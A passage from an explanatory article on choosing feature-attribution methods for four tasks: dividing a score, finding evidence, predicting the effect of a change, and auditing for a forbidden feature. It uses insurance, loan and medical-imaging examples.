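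The models' own reasoning helped most, but much of that help had little to do with the particular model, because one model's reasoning also improved predictions of another model's answers by 16 to 23 points. The researchers did not run this cross-model test on attributions. It would be useful there, because the reader learns about the passage, not the model being explained, from a sentence that helps equally in predicting every model's answers.

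### Matching the task to the method

Before choosing a method, the analyst should write down what someone will do with the scores. Four tasks cover most uses, and each has an experiment that can confirm or refute the attribution.

| Task | Suitable method | Experiment that should confirm it | Do group scores help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide up a score | IG or the Shapley value, from an agreed baseline | Run the model at the input and the baseline, and compare the difference with the total | Yes, for columns that carry the same information |
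| Find candidate evidence | Occlusion of sentences or documents, or IG when there are too many features to remove one by one | Remove the candidates together, then keep only the candidates | Yes, they reduce the search and are easier to read |
| Predict the effect of a change | Direct queries, with the gradient as a guide to small changes | Make the exact change and run the model | Only if the members would really change together |
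| Audit for a forbidden feature | Direct substitution, with attributions as a source of suspects | Change the feature in many inputs while keeping the rest fixed | Yes, if the information is spread over several features, but test the members too |

Complete methods are for **dividing up a score**. Suppose an insurer charges a customer €300 more than a standard customer and attributes €200 of the difference to mileage. This can be a fair way to itemise the bill if both sides accept the baseline and the rule for dividing the difference. The insurer should publish that rule. Driving less won't necessarily save the customer €200, though. If the mileage charge has a cap, as in $\min(x, 1)$, driving slightly less may save nothing. To know how much driving less would save, the customer needs a second figure, which the insurer can get by running the model with a lower mileage.

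**Finding candidate evidence** is the safest use of an attribution because a false lead does little harm. If an attribution picks ten sentences out of 500 and eight are irrelevant, the analyst has wasted only a few model runs. The greater danger is that the attribution misses evidence, such as a repeated fact. Removing all the candidates together tests whether the answer depends on them. If the answer stays the same, the model has other evidence and the search should continue. Keeping only the candidates tests whether they are enough on their own.

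**Predicting the effect of a change** is the task least suited to complete attributions. If the user has a specific change in mind, they can run the model once on the changed input, without an explanation method. If there are too many possible changes to try, they can use the gradient to find small ones and a counterfactual search to find larger ones, but they still have to run the model on each candidate. For a loan applicant, the changed file must also be realistic. If paying off a debt would use up savings, lowering only the debt in the file doesn't show the effect of paying it off. Scoring debt and savings as a group doesn't solve this by itself, because the usual group score measures the effect of moving both from their baseline values to the applicant's current values, not the effect of the change the applicant is considering.

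**Auditing for a forbidden feature** calls for the experiment Adebayo and colleagues used to decide which of their networks were faulty. The auditor adds the hospital tag to images without it and, where possible, removes it from images that have it, then counts how many predictions switch. An attribution score near zero for the tag on a few images is not a substitute for this test, because the network may use the tag only on other images, or opposite effects may cancel.

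Group scores are useful when the forbidden information is spread across several inputs, such as the pixels of a tag or columns that together reveal an applicant's ethnicity. Changing one such column may have no effect while the others still carry the information. The auditor should therefore change the whole group at once, and then each member separately in case their effects cancel in the group change.

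The number of test cases limits what a test with no failures can show. If adding the tag switches the model's prediction for none of 300 randomly chosen images, the true switch rate for images of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a scanner that examines a million patients a year, that still allows up to about 10,000 switched predictions.
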